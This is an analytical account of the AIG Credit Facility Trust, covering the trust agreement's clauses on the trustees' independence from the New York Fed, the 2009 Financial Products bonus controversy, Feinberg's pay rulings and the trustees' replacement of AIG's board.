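These careers can be used to argue for or against the trustees' independence. People who knew the Federal Reserve well could understand its requests and might find it easier to refuse them, but they might also share its outlook so fully that it never needed to ask. In *Statement of Jill M. Considine* (2009), Considine told Congress that her years as a banker, a regulator and the head of financial utilities had proved invaluable in her work as a trustee. The New York Fed would have had trouble finding people with that experience and no connection to any of the institutions involved. Even Feldberg's private-sector job was linked to the rescue, since Barclays was on the list of banks with significant exposure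 to AIG.

The trustees doubted how independent they would be. On 30 October 2008, while the agreement was still in draft, they sent Baxter a memorandum about Section 2.04(d). The draft gave them two goals to consider when they voted. One was to maximize AIG's ability to repay its loan. The other was for AIG's managers to avoid disrupting financial markets, which the draft described as in the best interests of AIG's stockholders. The trustees pointed out that these goals could conflict. Selling a subsidiary quickly, for example, might help repay the loan but unsettle a weak market.

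The New York Fed kept the section but made it advisory. In the final version, the trustees "are advised" that the New York Fed considers both goals consistent with maximizing the value of the shares. Under the agreement, these views are nonbinding, and the trustees have full discretion over any vote that the agreement does not specifically dictate. Feldberg testified that this satisfied the trustees.

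This was a real concession, because the trustees could now reject the New York Fed's view without breaking the agreement. But they still had the written opinion of the institution that had chosen them. That opinion is also hard to reconcile with the case for having a trust at all, since the New York Fed was telling the owner's representatives that repaying the lender was consistent with their own aim.

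Sarah Dahlgren, the head of the monitoring team, signed the agreement for the New York Fed. AIG took no part in drafting or approving it. The trustees then waited almost seven weeks for the shares, largely because AIG did business in all 50 states and about 140 foreign jurisdictions, and each had its own rules about who could take control of an insurer.

### Clauses that protected the trustees' discretion

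The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) opens with a declaration that the New York Fed does not intend to control the votes and wants the trustees to have "absolute discretion and control" over the stock, subject to the agreement's terms. Section 2.04 gave the trustees the exclusive right to vote the shares, including the right to elect and remove AIG's directors. Several other clauses made it harder for the New York Fed to interfere:

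- Section 1.03 made the Trust irrevocable, so the New York Fed could not cancel it after a vote it disliked. The Board of Governors could still do so by ending or amending its own authorization under Section 13(3).
- Section 5.01 barred the New York Fed from changing the terms by itself. It and the trustees could agree to fix an ambiguity, deal with something unforeseen or give the trustees more powers.
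- Section 2.04(g) allowed the trustees to ask the New York Fed for information it had gathered as AIG's lender, but required them to use their own judgment about it.
- Section 3.04 set each trustee's pay at $100,000 a year. AIG had to keep the Trust's account supplied with cash, and the New York Fed had to pay if AIG did not. Neither could put pressure on the trustees by withholding money.
- Section 3.05(a) freed the trustees from any contract that the New York Fed had signed and they had not, such as the Credit Agreement.

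The trustees could also hire lawyers, bankers and staff and rent an office. They had to tell the New York Fed the main terms before the Trust paid an adviser, but they did not need its approval. In April 2009, Andrews described them in *3 Trustees of A.I.G. Are Quiet, Perhaps to a Fault* as having "no office, no staff and almost no mission." The trustees had chosen not to build a staff. Considine and colleagues explained that doing so would have meant paying to repeat the New York Fed's work, so they relied at first on information from its officials, the Treasury, AIG and their consultants. They hired their own advisers when they saw a need.

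Section 2.03 required the trustees to cast all their votes together. They had to try to agree, and if they could not, two of the three could decide. Baxter called the use of three trustees instead of one an "additional safeguard." Feldberg (2009), in *Statement of Chester B. Feldberg*, stressed that the trustees worked collectively.

If one trustee was unavailable, the other two had to wait unless delay could do serious harm. If they went ahead and disagreed, they had to follow the recommendation of a majority of AIG's independent directors. In an extreme case, those directors could have decided how the trust, as majority shareholder, voted on their own re-election. The rule did at least keep the deciding vote away from the New York Fed.

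Two sections dealt with conflicts of interest, and the stricter one applied to AIG's directors. Under Section 2.04(e), the trustees could not elect anyone who was an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury, or had been one in the year before nomination. This ruled out the most obvious way for officials to take over the board, which was to fill it with people straight from either institution.

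Section 3.01 barred trustees from being officers or employees of the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, and from having a material financial interest in the New York Fed or AIG. It made an exception for Federal Reserve pensions, and that exception would have suited a man with Feldberg's career. A trustee's parent, spouse or child could not serve on the New York Fed's board of directors, but the wording did not bar the trustee from serving. The section also imposed no waiting period on people who had just left these institutions, and it did not mention the banks that had traded with AIG. A person whose ties to the New York Fed were too close for a seat on AIG's board could therefore still be eligible to choose the board's members.

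The agreement also limited what the trustees could do to AIG. Section 2.04(f) barred them from becoming directors or running the company from day to day. They accepted this readily, and told Congress that a "shadow board" would make it impossible to recruit good directors and managers. Section 3.05(i) gave them more room because it directed them to work with AIG and its board on governance procedures that satisfied the trustees. A majority shareholder can use wording like that to put a good deal of pressure on a company.

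### Clauses that tied the trustees to the New York Fed

The New York Fed's influence started with appointments. It chose the trustees in consultation with the Treasury under Section 1.02, and filled vacancies the same way under Section 3.02, after also consulting the remaining trustees. Consultation could give the Treasury substantial influence. When Peter Langerman, who ran a group of investment funds at Franklin Templeton, replaced Foshee in 2010, the New York Fed disclosed that the Treasury had recommended him. The three trustees were supposed to keep politics out of AIG's votes, but a department under the president had proposed one of them.

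Section 3.02 also provided two ways to remove a trustee. The other trustees could remove one if they consulted the New York Fed first and agreed unanimously, in good faith, that a replacement was best for the Trust. Under Section 3.02(d), the New York Fed could also remove a trustee when prosecutors had charged the trustee with a serious crime of dishonesty, or when it "reasonably determined", in consultation with the Treasury, that the trustee was untrustworthy or derelict in duty. The removal took effect as soon as the other trustees received written notice.

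Some summaries omit this power. The New Bagehot Project, for instance, describes only removal by the other trustees. The omission matters because the New York Fed would have judged whether a trustee had been derelict, and the agreement did not provide for a hearing first. But the word "reasonably" gave a dismissed trustee a point to argue in court, and voting against the New York Fed's wishes is not dereliction in any ordinary sense. The power suited cases where a trustee neglected or abused the job, but it was a poor means of punishing one who disagreed.

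Section 2.04(c) dictated the outcome of four votes in advance. The trustees had to support these changes to AIG's charter and related documents:

- The number of common shares AIG could issue would rise from 5 billion to 19 billion, and the limit on preferred shares from 6 million to 13 billion. The par value of a common share, a nominal minimum price, would fall from $2.50 to a millionth of a dollar.
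- AIG would divide the Trust's 100,000 shares into a much larger number, without changing the size of the stake.
- AIG's directors would no longer need the shareholders' consent to pledge all or most of the company's assets to a lender.
- The preferred shares that the Treasury had bought with TARP money would rank ahead of the Trust's own shares if AIG had to pay its investors.

None of these votes concerned who would run AIG. The increase in common shares would eventually let the Trust convert its preferred stock into shares it could sell, which any trustee would probably have wanted. But the change to the rules on pledging assets helped the New York Fed as a lender, and the change in ranking helped the Treasury at the Trust's expense. An independent shareholder might have asked for something in return. The cost to the public was small, since money from either set of shares went to the government,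 but the clause shows that officials did not leave a decision to the trustees when the loan or the Treasury's investment depended on it. The New York Fed's announcement that it could not exercise "any discretion or control" over the votes was therefore slightly too strong, because it had used its discretion over these four when it wrote the agreement.

Section 2.05 required the trustees to write a plan for selling the stock that maximized its value, and to complete the sale within a reasonable time after AIG had repaid the loan and the Treasury had disposed of its TARP shares. The New York Fed, after consulting the Treasury, had to approve every sale in advance. The trustees could therefore decide how to vote the stake, but not when the government would stop being AIG's largest owner. J. Mark McWatters, a member of the Congressional Oversight Panel, thought a trust might prolong the government's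 exit and make bailouts seem more palatable.

The New York Fed also controlled the Trust's defense against lawsuits. Under Section 2.07 it chose the lawyers and ran any negotiations, and the trustees could not settle a case or admit liability without its consent. In return, the New York Fed needed a trustee's agreement to any settlement that involved personal liability or an admission of wrongdoing, and it had to pay for separate lawyers if it was a party to the case and its interests conflicted with the trustees'. Free legal defense was valuable to three people on part-time pay. But if shareholders had sued the Trust for favoring the New York Fed, the New York Fed would have managed the Trust's defense.

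Section 4.01 required the trustees to send the New York Fed monthly statements of the Trust's holdings and quarterly summaries of its votes and its efforts to sell. They also had to hand over the minutes of their meetings, copies of anything AIG sent them as trustees, and the sale plan, and to meet New York Fed representatives at least once a quarter. A beneficiary would normally expect some of these reports, but here they went to the lender. The trustees addressed formal notices to Dahlgren, who also supervised AIG on the lender's behalf, with a copy to Baxter. The minutes were the most intrusive requirement, because trustees who know that the New York Fed will read them may be less frank about disagreeing with it.

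Under Section 3.05(g), if the trustees found the agreement's meaning unclear, they could decline to act until the New York Fed sent signed instructions, which they then had to follow. The New York Fed could therefore interpret the trustees' duties, but only after the trustees had decided that there was a real ambiguity. Under Section 6.07, the New York Fed could ask a federal court to order the trustees to carry out their obligations, and the trustees could ask a court to enforce the New York Fed's obligations to them.

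No clause allowed the New York Fed to tell the trustees whom to elect to AIG's board. The New York Fed's formal powers were strongest over who served as a trustee, when the Trust sold its shares and how it defended itself in court. The text alone does not show how the trustees used their discretion, or whether courts thought they had any.

### Verret's objections to the trustees' duties and protections

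J. W. Verret, a law professor at George Mason University, criticized the agreement at a congressional hearing in May 2009. Geithner, by then Treasury secretary, had announced plans for another trust to manage the government's stake in Citigroup and other banks, and Verret (2009), in *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, feared that officials would copy the AIG agreement's defects. He praised the trustees and objected only to the trust's structure.

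He objected first to Section 3.03(a), which protected trustees who acted "in or not opposed to the best interests of the Treasury." He thought they should have served taxpayers, because a duty to the Treasury Department would let an administration's short-term political interests influence a trust that was meant to keep them out. As an example, he cited government-owned banks in Italy, which charged lower interest in the south, a region that mattered to the governing coalition.

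The agreement's definitions largely answer this. They treat "Treasury" and "Treasury Department" as separate terms, and Section 1.01 explains that money for the Treasury goes into the government's general fund. The trustees therefore owed their duty to the public purse rather than to the department or its secretary, which is close to what Verret wanted. But the agreement did not explain how to distinguish the Treasury's interests from the department's views when the department had a strong opinion about what was good for the Treasury. The trustees would have had to work that out themselves, and Verret was right that a stubborn secretary could have made it uncomfortable.

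Verret's complaint about Section 3.05(b) is harder to dismiss. Trustees normally cannot take for themselves an investment opportunity that they learn about through their work. Under this clause, the AIG trustees had no duty to offer such opportunities to AIG, the New York Fed or the Treasury, and Verret warned that they could in theory invest in secret. The trustees had other jobs and directorships, so a duty to offer AIG every business idea would have been unworkable, but the clause could have limited the duty to opportunities they learned about as trustees. There is no sign that any of them exploited the clause.

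Verret called the trustees' liability protections the most generous he had ever seen for people managing other people's money. Under Section 3.03(a) of the trust agreement, trustees were not liable if they acted in good faith, reasonably believed that they were following the agreement and not harming the Treasury's interests, and had no reasonable cause to think their conduct unlawful. Under Section 3.03(d), the Trust would cover their losses and legal costs as long as they had no reasonable cause to think their conduct unlawful, a test that did not mention good faith.

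His objection is strong because of the gap between the two tests. Suppose a trustee voted in bad faith but had no reason to think the vote illegal. A court could hold the trustee liable, and the trustee could then ask the Trust to pay. If the Trust was short of cash, the New York Fed would pay and recover the money from AIG, as AIG confirmed in a January 2009 filing. Section 2.06 put these debts ahead of the Treasury when the Trust distributed money from selling shares, so the Treasury might have ended up paying for its own compensation. A court might have refused to enforce the promise in so blatant a case, or decided that a trustee acting in bad faith must have suspected the conduct was unlawful, but careful drafters would not have relied on that.

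The case for generous protection is that the job was hard and badly paid for its risks. Each trustee earned $100,000 a year to control a company at the center of a public scandal, and some of its other shareholders were likely to sue. Trustees who feared for their savings might have refused the job, or done whatever the New York Fed wanted to stay safe. That is a good reason to protect trustees who make honest mistakes, but not those who act in bad faith, and Verret was right that the agreement should have excluded bad faith.

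### Davidoff's objection to the lack of supervision

Steven Davidoff, a specialist in takeover law, criticized the arrangement in the *New York Times* in March 2009. According to the New Bagehot Project's summary, he argued that nobody was supervising the trustees and that they could elect unqualified directors, or people they already had ties to, as long as they did not act against the government's interests. He did not accuse them of electing such directors.

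Davidoff had a point about the choice of directors. Apart from the one-year ban on officials and the general standard of good faith, the agreement set no qualifications for the people the trustees elected, and it had no clause against choosing friends or business partners. AIG's other shareholders could do nothing about a poor choice, because they had only about a fifth of the votes and Section 6.02 was written to give no rights to outsiders.

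The trustees did have a supervisor, the New York Fed, which received their minutes and reports, met them every quarter, and could remove a trustee for dereliction. A trustee who filled AIG's board with unqualified friends would have risked dismissal under Section 3.02(d). This supervision answers Davidoff, but it weakens the claim that the trustees were independent, because their supervisor was the lender whose interests they might have to oppose. An inspector general or a court could have supervised them without that conflict, though either would have needed time to acquire the knowledge of AIG that the New York Fed already had.

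The New York Fed did not use this defense in public. Its February 2010 *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* answered the question "Who oversees the Trust?" by saying that the trustees were "fully independent" and that the agreement legally bound them to act in the best interest of the Treasury and taxpayers. The answer did not name an overseer or mention that the New York Fed could dismiss the trustees.

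## The fight over pay at AIG

On 13 March 2009, nine days after the Trust received its shares, AIG paid about $168 million to some 400 employees of Financial Products, the unit whose swaps had nearly bankrupted the company. The president, members of Congress and New York's attorney general wanted AIG to withhold the money or get it back. For the first time since the trustees took control of AIG's votes, politicians had a strong reason to interfere in one of the company's decisions.

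### What AIG had promised

*Extent of Federal Agencies' Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009), an audit by TARP's special inspector general (SIGTARP), traces the payments to a plan that Financial Products created in December 2007 and offered to its employees in writing in early 2008. The unit's pay had depended heavily on its results, and losses on the swaps were wiping out that pay. AIG feared that employees would leave, so it promised them retention awards for staying until a set date. By March 2009, employees had lost around $790 million in future pay.

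The awards came to about $475 million over two years. AIG paid nearly $69 million in December 2008 and the $168 million in March 2009 (officials usually said $165 million), and it expected to pay $198 million in March 2010. The March 2009 awards averaged just over $400,000, or two and a half times base salary. They ranged from $700 for a file administrator to more than $4 million for an executive vice president. AIG said it needed to keep everyone who would wind down the unit's trades, but it also paid $7,700 to a kitchen assistant, whom it could presumably have replaced.

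Other accounts date the contracts slightly later. Geithner wrote as Treasury secretary that AIG had negotiated them in April 2008. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ailing AIG stands by need for bonuses*, an AIG spokesman linked the plan to the departure of the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, in February 2008. SIGTARP's dates are probably the most reliable, because its auditors reviewed the plan itself. All the dates fall before the rescue, so neither Liddy nor any federal official had agreed to the awards.

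But they also fall after the swaps had started to lose money. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, investigated the payments and found that the contracts set most people's awards at 100 percent of their 2007 bonuses, as quoted in Emptywheel's blog post *Time to Get Geithner under Oath on AIG*. The plan therefore protected employees from the results of the unit's own bets, which angered people at least as much as the amounts did.

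### Who knew, and when

The New York Fed learned of the pay plan first, when AIG executives explained it to Fed officials on 29 September 2008. Two days later, the executives told a New York Fed vice president roughly how much it would cost. The officials mainly wanted to know whether the plan would tempt traders to delay selling assets to avoid recording losses. The leaders of the monitoring team recalled learning the size of the awards only on 11 November, at a meeting of the AIG board's pay committee.

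AIG's headquarters did not have complete information about pay across the company. AIG had about 630 pay plans and some 60 payroll systems, and many of its businesses could approve bonuses themselves. In May 2009 Darrell Issa complained that AIG had first reported $120 million in bonuses for 2008 and then $454 million. There may be an innocent explanation, which is that the first number left out bonuses managed by the businesses. According to SIGTARP, headquarters managed a bonus pool of about $122 million and the businesses managed roughly $330 million more.

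The New York Fed had already shown that it could change pay at AIG. In October 2008 it objected in writing to plans to pay more than $1 billion in bonuses, retention awards and deferred pay across the company. AIG later cut the 2008 bonus pool for its senior partners, a group of top executives, to 30 percent below the 2007 level and tied part of the money to progress in repaying the government. The Financial Products awards would have been harder to change because employees had signed contracts, but the auditors found no attempt to negotiate the awards down before March.

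Treasury officials knew much less about the bonuses than the New York Fed did. When they bought AIG shares with TARP money in November 2008, they restricted the bonuses of 57 senior executives without asking for the pay data that the New York Fed had collected. None of the 57 was due a Financial Products award. On 28 February 2009 the New York Fed emailed Treasury lawyers the amounts and dates of those awards, and warned that "it will not be easy for Treasury and the Fed to defend." A Treasury official told the auditors that the email had not raised any concerns. Geithner's staff told him about the awards on 10 March, three days before they were paid.

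Geithner had been running the New York Fed when its officials learned about the awards, so many people doubted that he had heard of them so late. SIGTARP found no indication that he knew the amounts or the timing before 10 March. On 18 March, Liddy told a House subcommittee that Geithner had withdrawn from AIG matters after his nomination as Treasury secretary (U.S. Congress, 2009). Speaking from memory, Liddy also said Geithner had told him that he first heard of the awards about a week before the two men spoke, which would put it several days earlier than SIGTARP's date.

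SIGTARP blamed both institutions for failing to tell Geithner in time. Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general, was harsher in Central Banking's *Barofsky*, saying the Treasury had provided "virtually none" of the oversight it owed. He added that the New York Fed had watched AIG's pay with its own concerns in mind, which differed from the Treasury's. A lender worries about whether bonuses will use up cash or encourage bad trades, and has less reason to consider how voters will react.

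Some members of Congress had also known about the payments in advance. Paul Kanjorski, who chaired the hearing, had learned of them about two months earlier and urged Liddy to do everything he could to stop them.

### Liddy's case for paying

Geithner telephoned Liddy to object, and Liddy replied in a letter. Insurance Journal (2009) quotes him as telling Geithner that "AIG's hands are tied," although he promised sharp cuts in the 2009 salaries of the unit's top executives. PBS (2009) reported that he called the arrangements "distasteful and difficult" to recommend. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) dates the letter to 12 March, but the Los Angeles Times dates it to Saturday 14 March. If the later date is right, AIG had started making the payments the day before Liddy recommended them in the letter.

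Liddy also warned Geithner in a letter that AIG would lose talented staff if they thought their pay was "subject to continued and arbitrary adjustment by the U.S. Treasury." The quotation comes from Crooks and Liars (2009), a blog that reposted a news report on the letter.

At the hearing, he said he would never have approved the contracts, but had decided to pay them based on an assessment of risk as much as on legal advice. Financial Products still had derivatives with a face value of $1.6 trillion, down from $2.7 trillion at the start of 2008. He feared that if the people who understood those trades left, the portfolio might "blow up" and undo the rescue. He also feared a cross-default, in which a company's failure to meet one obligation counts as a default on others. He thought paying $165 million to reduce these risks was "a good trade."

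The comparison made the payments look smaller than they were. The $1.6 trillion was a notional amount, the sum used to calculate what each side of a contract owes, and AIG could not have lost anything close to all of it. But losing even a small percentage of it would have cost far more than $165 million. It is harder to judge how many employees would have left without the awards, or how much damage their departure would have done, because AIG did pay and Liddy's prediction was never tested.

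Donald Manzullo, a Republican congressman, pointed out that seven recipients had already left. Liddy replied that they had earned their awards by finishing the wind-down of their part of the business. That makes sense if the awards were for completing a job, though the name "retention" suggested they were for staying. Liddy also said that the people mainly responsible for the swaps had left, and that most recipients worked on other trades.

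One of those recipients, Jake DeSantis, resigned on 25 March in an open letter to Liddy in the *New York Times*. DeSantis was an executive vice president in the unit's profitable commodities business. He felt betrayed because Liddy had approved the awards and then publicly called them distasteful.

The legal case for paying was strong. SIGTARP lists three sets of lawyers who considered the contracts:

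- AIG's outside law firm, Paul Hastings, concluded in writing that AIG had to pay. Its opinion is dated 16 March, three days after the payments.
- Davis Polk, which advised both the Treasury and the New York Fed on AIG, told Treasury officials that the contracts looked binding.
- The Justice Department, which Geithner asked for ways to recover the money, concluded on 27 March that the alternatives to paying had little chance of success.

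Congress had also weakened its own position in February 2009, when it passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. The act restricted bonuses at companies with TARP money but exempted those promised in contracts signed by 11 February.

### Whether AIG could have refused or renegotiated

Kanjorski, a former lawyer, thought AIG should have withheld the money and told its employees, "Sue us." He reminded Liddy that insurers often delay payment until a customer takes them to court, and said he had seen Liddy's former company do it. A lawsuit might have lasted two or three years. If AIG had gone bankrupt in the meantime, the employees would have had to wait with other creditors to be paid.

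If AIG lost a lawsuit over the pay, Connecticut law might have allowed the employees double damages, which could have added about another $168 million, plus legal costs. AIG could have afforded this, but Liddy cared more about keeping the staff, and a lawsuit would not have helped him do that.

Renegotiation would have been less hostile, and there is evidence that it was possible. Cuomo found that Financial Products employees had agreed to salaries of $1 for 2009 in exchange for their awards, so AIG had already bargained with them over pay. Liddy also testified that AIG was paying nothing to Cassano and a few other former leaders of the unit, "despite what the contracts say," so he was evidently willing to break some contracts with people he did not need.

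Cuomo's other example is weaker evidence. In beSpacific's *Attorney General Cuomo Letter to AIG CEO Regarding Bonuses*, he wrote that AIG had agreed at his request to pay nothing from a $600 million pool of deferred pay at Financial Products. But AIG told SIGTARP's auditors that losses had wiped out the unit's deferred pay by the autumn of 2008, so AIG gave up nothing if that was the same pool.

The government's best leverage was probably its money. The Treasury was about to offer AIG up to $30 billion more and did not sign the agreement until 17 April. SIGTARP thought this might have given Geithner a chance to force a renegotiation if he had known sooner. A threat to let AIG fail over bonuses would not have been believable, for the same reason Baxter gave about the swap counterparties. But the Treasury could have made smaller awards a condition of the new money, and employees who knew bankruptcy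 would make them ordinary creditors had some reason to accept.

The lawyers were probably right that AIG owed the money. Liddy's claim that AIG had no choice but to pay was weaker, because a company that owes money can still ask to pay less. AIG executives told SIGTARP that they had not considered negotiation an option before the payments, but that it became more realistic after the public outcry.

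### How politicians tried to recover the money

On 17 March, Geithner told Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, that the president had asked him to look for every way to recover the awards (Geithner, 2009, *Treasury Department Releases Text of Letter From Secretary Geithner to Hill Leadership*). Geithner had already demanded that Liddy scrap or reduce the payments still to come. He now promised to make AIG reimburse the Treasury out of its operations and to deduct the same amount from the $30 billion, which is why the April commitment came to about $29.8 billion. SIGTARP noted that the agreement gave AIG five years to repay the $165 million but did not change the awards due in 2010.

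These repayments were largely symbolic, because AIG depended on government money and the public already owned most of the company. But they show how easily the Treasury could put conditions on AIG without any votes, as Geithner did through the terms of the next round of aid.

At the hearing the next day, Liddy said that he had asked everyone who received more than $100,000 to return at least half. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, demanded the names of those who had not given the money back and said he would seek a subpoena if necessary. Cuomo had already issued one. Liddy asked for confidentiality and read out some of the threats AIG had received, including one to execute executives and their families with piano wire. Frank called the threats despicable but did not withdraw his request.

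The next day, 19 March, the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90 percent tax on bonuses at companies that had received more than $5 billion from TARP. It would have applied to employees with household incomes above $250,000, including many at large banks who had no connection to AIG. Brad Sherman, a congressman and tax lawyer, had argued that a tax was a surer way to recover the money than a lawsuit. Critics thought it unfair, and possibly unconstitutional, to tax a small group of unpopular people on money they had already received.

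The Senate never passed the tax. It later used the bill for unrelated legislation, which became law in August 2010 and funded teachers' jobs and Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. The House vote probably still had an effect, because recipients who expected to lose 90 percent had less reason to refuse Liddy's request for half.

By 31 August 2009, employees had promised to return about $45 million and had returned just over $19 million, according to SIGTARP. Some who had promised money had left the company. Others wanted to know first whether AIG would pay their 2010 awards.

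### What the trustees could do

SIGTARP's auditors traced the payments through AIG, the New York Fed and the Treasury without mentioning the trustees. The omission is understandable, because AIG did not need a shareholder vote to honor employment contracts and the trust agreement barred the trustees from managing the company. The trustees could have threatened to replace directors who allowed the payments, but they had only nine days to act, and new directors would have inherited the same contracts.

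Frank's proposal at the hearing would have given the trustees a larger part. He wanted the government to "assert greater ownership rights" and sue over the bonuses as AIG's owner, arguing that the employees had performed too badly to deserve them. He thought this would be legally stronger than having a regulator interfere in a private contract. Sherman described the idea as a shareholder derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. But the Trust legally owned the government's voting shares, so the trustees would have had to decide whether such a suit was good for the value of the stake. The plan also had a practical weakness, because the employees had earned the bonuses by staying, not by performing well.

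Liddy treated the New York Fed's approval as necessary. He testified that its officials could say "yea or nay" on anything AIG decided. He usually asked whether they were comfortable with a decision. They had not said no to the awards, which Liddy took as consent and Dudley presented as restraint.

In early May, about two months after the payments, the trustees wrote to Liddy asking him, AIG's managers and its board to review all the company's pay programs and design a single system by the end of the year. They also asked for progress reports at least once a quarter. Considine and colleagues told Congress that they wanted pay to reward lasting value, discourage excessive risk and take account of what comparable companies paid.

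These were sensible answers to the problems SIGTARP later described, especially the hundreds of separate plans that headquarters could not track. The letter included no attempt to recover the March awards, and the trustees could not order AIG to follow it. At a hearing on 13 May, transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *AIG* (2009), a congressman asked whether the trustees' pay proposal would be on the agenda of the next shareholder meeting. Considine replied, "That does not go before the shareholders." The trustees had influence because the directors knew the Trust could replace them.

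The Recovery Act gave the trustees one formal vote on pay, because it required companies with TARP money to let shareholders vote on executive pay. The Trust had enough shares to decide the result at AIG, but the vote was not binding and covered senior executives rather than the staff of Financial Products.

The trustees said that they shared the public's concern about large bonuses, but they also told Congress that new laws or Treasury rules might stop AIG from attracting and keeping the people it needed. They listed this among the things outside their control that could reduce the value of the stake. Considine explained that the businesses AIG planned to sell would need good managers, who would expect competitive pay. The trustees were thinking like shareholders, and their interest in a high sale price put them closer to Liddy than to his critics in Congress.

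### Feinberg's rulings and Benmosche's threat to resign

After the March payments, AIG began asking the Treasury to approve pay decisions for anyone earning more than $250,000. Treasury officials answered only urgent requests, saying they had no objection. In June 2009 the Treasury replaced this improvised system with new rules and a Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. AIG and six other heavily assisted companies each needed his approval for what they paid their 25 top executives and highest earners. For the next 75, they needed his approval only for the structure of pay, meaning the mix of salary, stock and bonuses.

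Feinberg's authority came from the conditions attached to TARP money. The Treasury could not vote the Trust's shares, but Feinberg, a Treasury official, could now set the pay of AIG's chief executive. The trustees had no part in his rulings.

Feinberg had much less power over the Financial Products awards, because the contracts were older than the rules. He told AIG that the $198 million due in March 2010 was too much, but his opinion was not binding. Romanek (2009) observed in *SIGTARP Issues AIG Compensation Audit Report* that Feinberg and others were finding little legal authority to limit the payments. Feinberg could, however, consider earlier awards when he set future pay for people under his review, and he insisted that they return everything they had promised. In February 2010 AIG paid about $100 million early to employees who accepted smaller awards, and it counted the reductions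 toward the $45 million that employees had promised to return.

SIGTARP worried that Feinberg's demands would drive away more employees and make it harder for AIG to repay the government. The New York Fed had spent a year studying AIG's pay, but SIGTARP found that Feinberg had not consulted it until the auditors recommended doing so. Meanwhile, the New York Fed was advising AIG on pay packages that Feinberg might reject.

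Feinberg issued his first rulings on 22 October 2009. He generally limited cash salaries to $500,000 and moved much of the remaining pay into stock that executives had to hold for years. FindLaw's *Proposed Compensation Structure* contains his 2010 rules for the next 75 employees, which exempted anyone whose pay fell within a $500,000 "safe harbor."

Feinberg made a large exception for Robert Benmosche, who had succeeded Liddy in August. Benmosche received a salary of $7 million, including $3 million in cash, and could earn up to $3.5 million more in incentives. Liddy had worked for $1 a year, but few experienced executives would have done the same, and Feinberg seems to have accepted that AIG had to pay to get one.

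Benmosche still objected to the limits on his colleagues' pay. In November 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had told AIG's directors he was thinking of resigning over the limits. He then wrote to employees that he was committed to the company, and he stayed until 2014. The threat was serious because AIG had been through several chief executives in a few years, and another departure might have lowered the value of the government's shares. Neither AIG's directors nor the trustees who elected them could lift Feinberg's limits.

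Old contracts also limited Feinberg's power over severance for executives who left. Senator Grassley had repeatedly asked why AIG was allowed to give departing executives millions of dollars. Grassley (2010) wrote that Feinberg had called the payments outrageous and unjustified but said AIG had to make them.

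## The trustees as majority shareholder, 2009 to 2011

The trustees could do little about the March 2009 bonuses, because AIG could pay them without a shareholder vote. Shareholders did elect the directors, and the trustees used the Trust's shares mainly to replace AIG's board. They then relied on the board to hire a new chief executive and decide which businesses to sell.

### A new board of directors

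The trustees spent their first weeks interviewing AIG's managers, directors and auditors, and officials at the New York Fed and the Treasury. Considine and her fellow trustees told Congress they had studied how the board's committees worked and whether the directors had the skills for a company in AIG's condition. They made AIG's governance their first priority. Foshee, who had taken over the pipeline company El Paso in 2003 after rumors of bankruptcy and a public fight over its board, said AIG needed "a fresh start, a reset if you will."

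The trustees searched for candidates through Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits executives and directors. They also consulted the New York Fed extensively, because its staff had been watching AIG's directors at work and the trustees did not attend board meetings. The New York Fed had its own views about who should serve. Dahlgren had recommended new directors to Geithner in October 2008, before the Trust existed. The next month Dennis Dammerman, a retired vice chairman of General Electric, joined the board. *New Director Leads AIG CEO Search* (Zuill, 2009) reported that government officials had picked him.

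The trust agreement did not require the trustees to consult the New York Fed about directors and gave it no veto over their candidates. The public record does not make clear whether the New York Fed's staff only supplied information or also steered the choice.

By 13 May the trustees had recommended five candidates, and AIG had proposed a sixth. Liddy said the board had made the selections "working closely" with the trustees, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009), but Feldberg told Congress that "essentially, that proposal is our proposal." Feldberg's version is probably more accurate, because directors who refused the trustees' candidates could have lost their seats at the next election.

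Insurance Journal's *AIG Names 6 Independent Directors* (2009) lists the nominees. Harvey Golub had run American Express from 1993 to 2001. Steve Miller had taken the car-parts maker Delphi into bankruptcy, and Douglas Steenland had done the same with Northwest Airlines. Arthur Martinez had run the retailer Sears, Laurette Koellner had been a senior executive at Boeing, and Christopher Lynch had been a partner at the accounting firm KPMG. None was mainly an insurance executive, but several had dealt with companies in serious trouble.

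ThinkAdvisor's *AIG Nominates Outsiders* (2009) reported that the new independent directors would hold more than half the seats. Foshee also counted Liddy, Dammerman and another recent arrival, Suzanne Nora Johnson, and concluded that AIG would have "effectively nine new board members" out of eleven.

AIG's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2009) set the election for 30 June. There were eleven candidates for eleven seats, and each needed more votes in favor than against, with the common shares and the Trust's shares counted together. The Trust had about 77.9 percent of the votes, so it could elect or reject any candidate by itself.

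The shareholders had ten other proposals to consider. One came from a shareholder who wanted to move AIG's legal home from Delaware to North Dakota, whose law gave shareholders more rights. The board opposed it. Two were charter changes, on pledging assets and on the ranking of the Treasury's shares, that the trust agreement had already directed the trustees to support. The contract under which the Trust bought its shares also required AIG's directors to recommend both changes to the other shareholders. According to the New Bagehot Project, the Trust voted on ten of the eleven items. Because of a court challenge, it did not vote on increasing the number of common shares AIG could issue.

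After AIG's 2010 annual meeting, eleven of its thirteen directors were Trust nominees. The trustees had recommended only five new directors in 2009, so the eleven probably included some sitting directors whom they chose to keep.

In April 2010 the Treasury chose the other two directors, Donald Layton, a former banker, and Ronald Rittenmeyer, a former technology executive. AIG had missed four quarterly dividends on the preferred shares that the Treasury had bought with TARP money, and the terms of those shares then let the Treasury elect directors. The Trust could not prevent this, because it controlled only the votes attached to its own shares. The Treasury, a department under the president, therefore put two people on AIG's board directly while the Trust, which was meant to keep officials out of AIG's elections, was still in place.

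### Whether better directors were enough

Nicola Sharpe, a law professor at the University of Illinois, doubted that a new board would solve AIG's problem. In a 2011 article quoted by the New Bagehot Project, she argued that having the trustees elect skilled and respected directors "may pacify the public" without fixing the weak board monitoring that had helped ruin companies. She thought this approach also created new difficulties for regulators.

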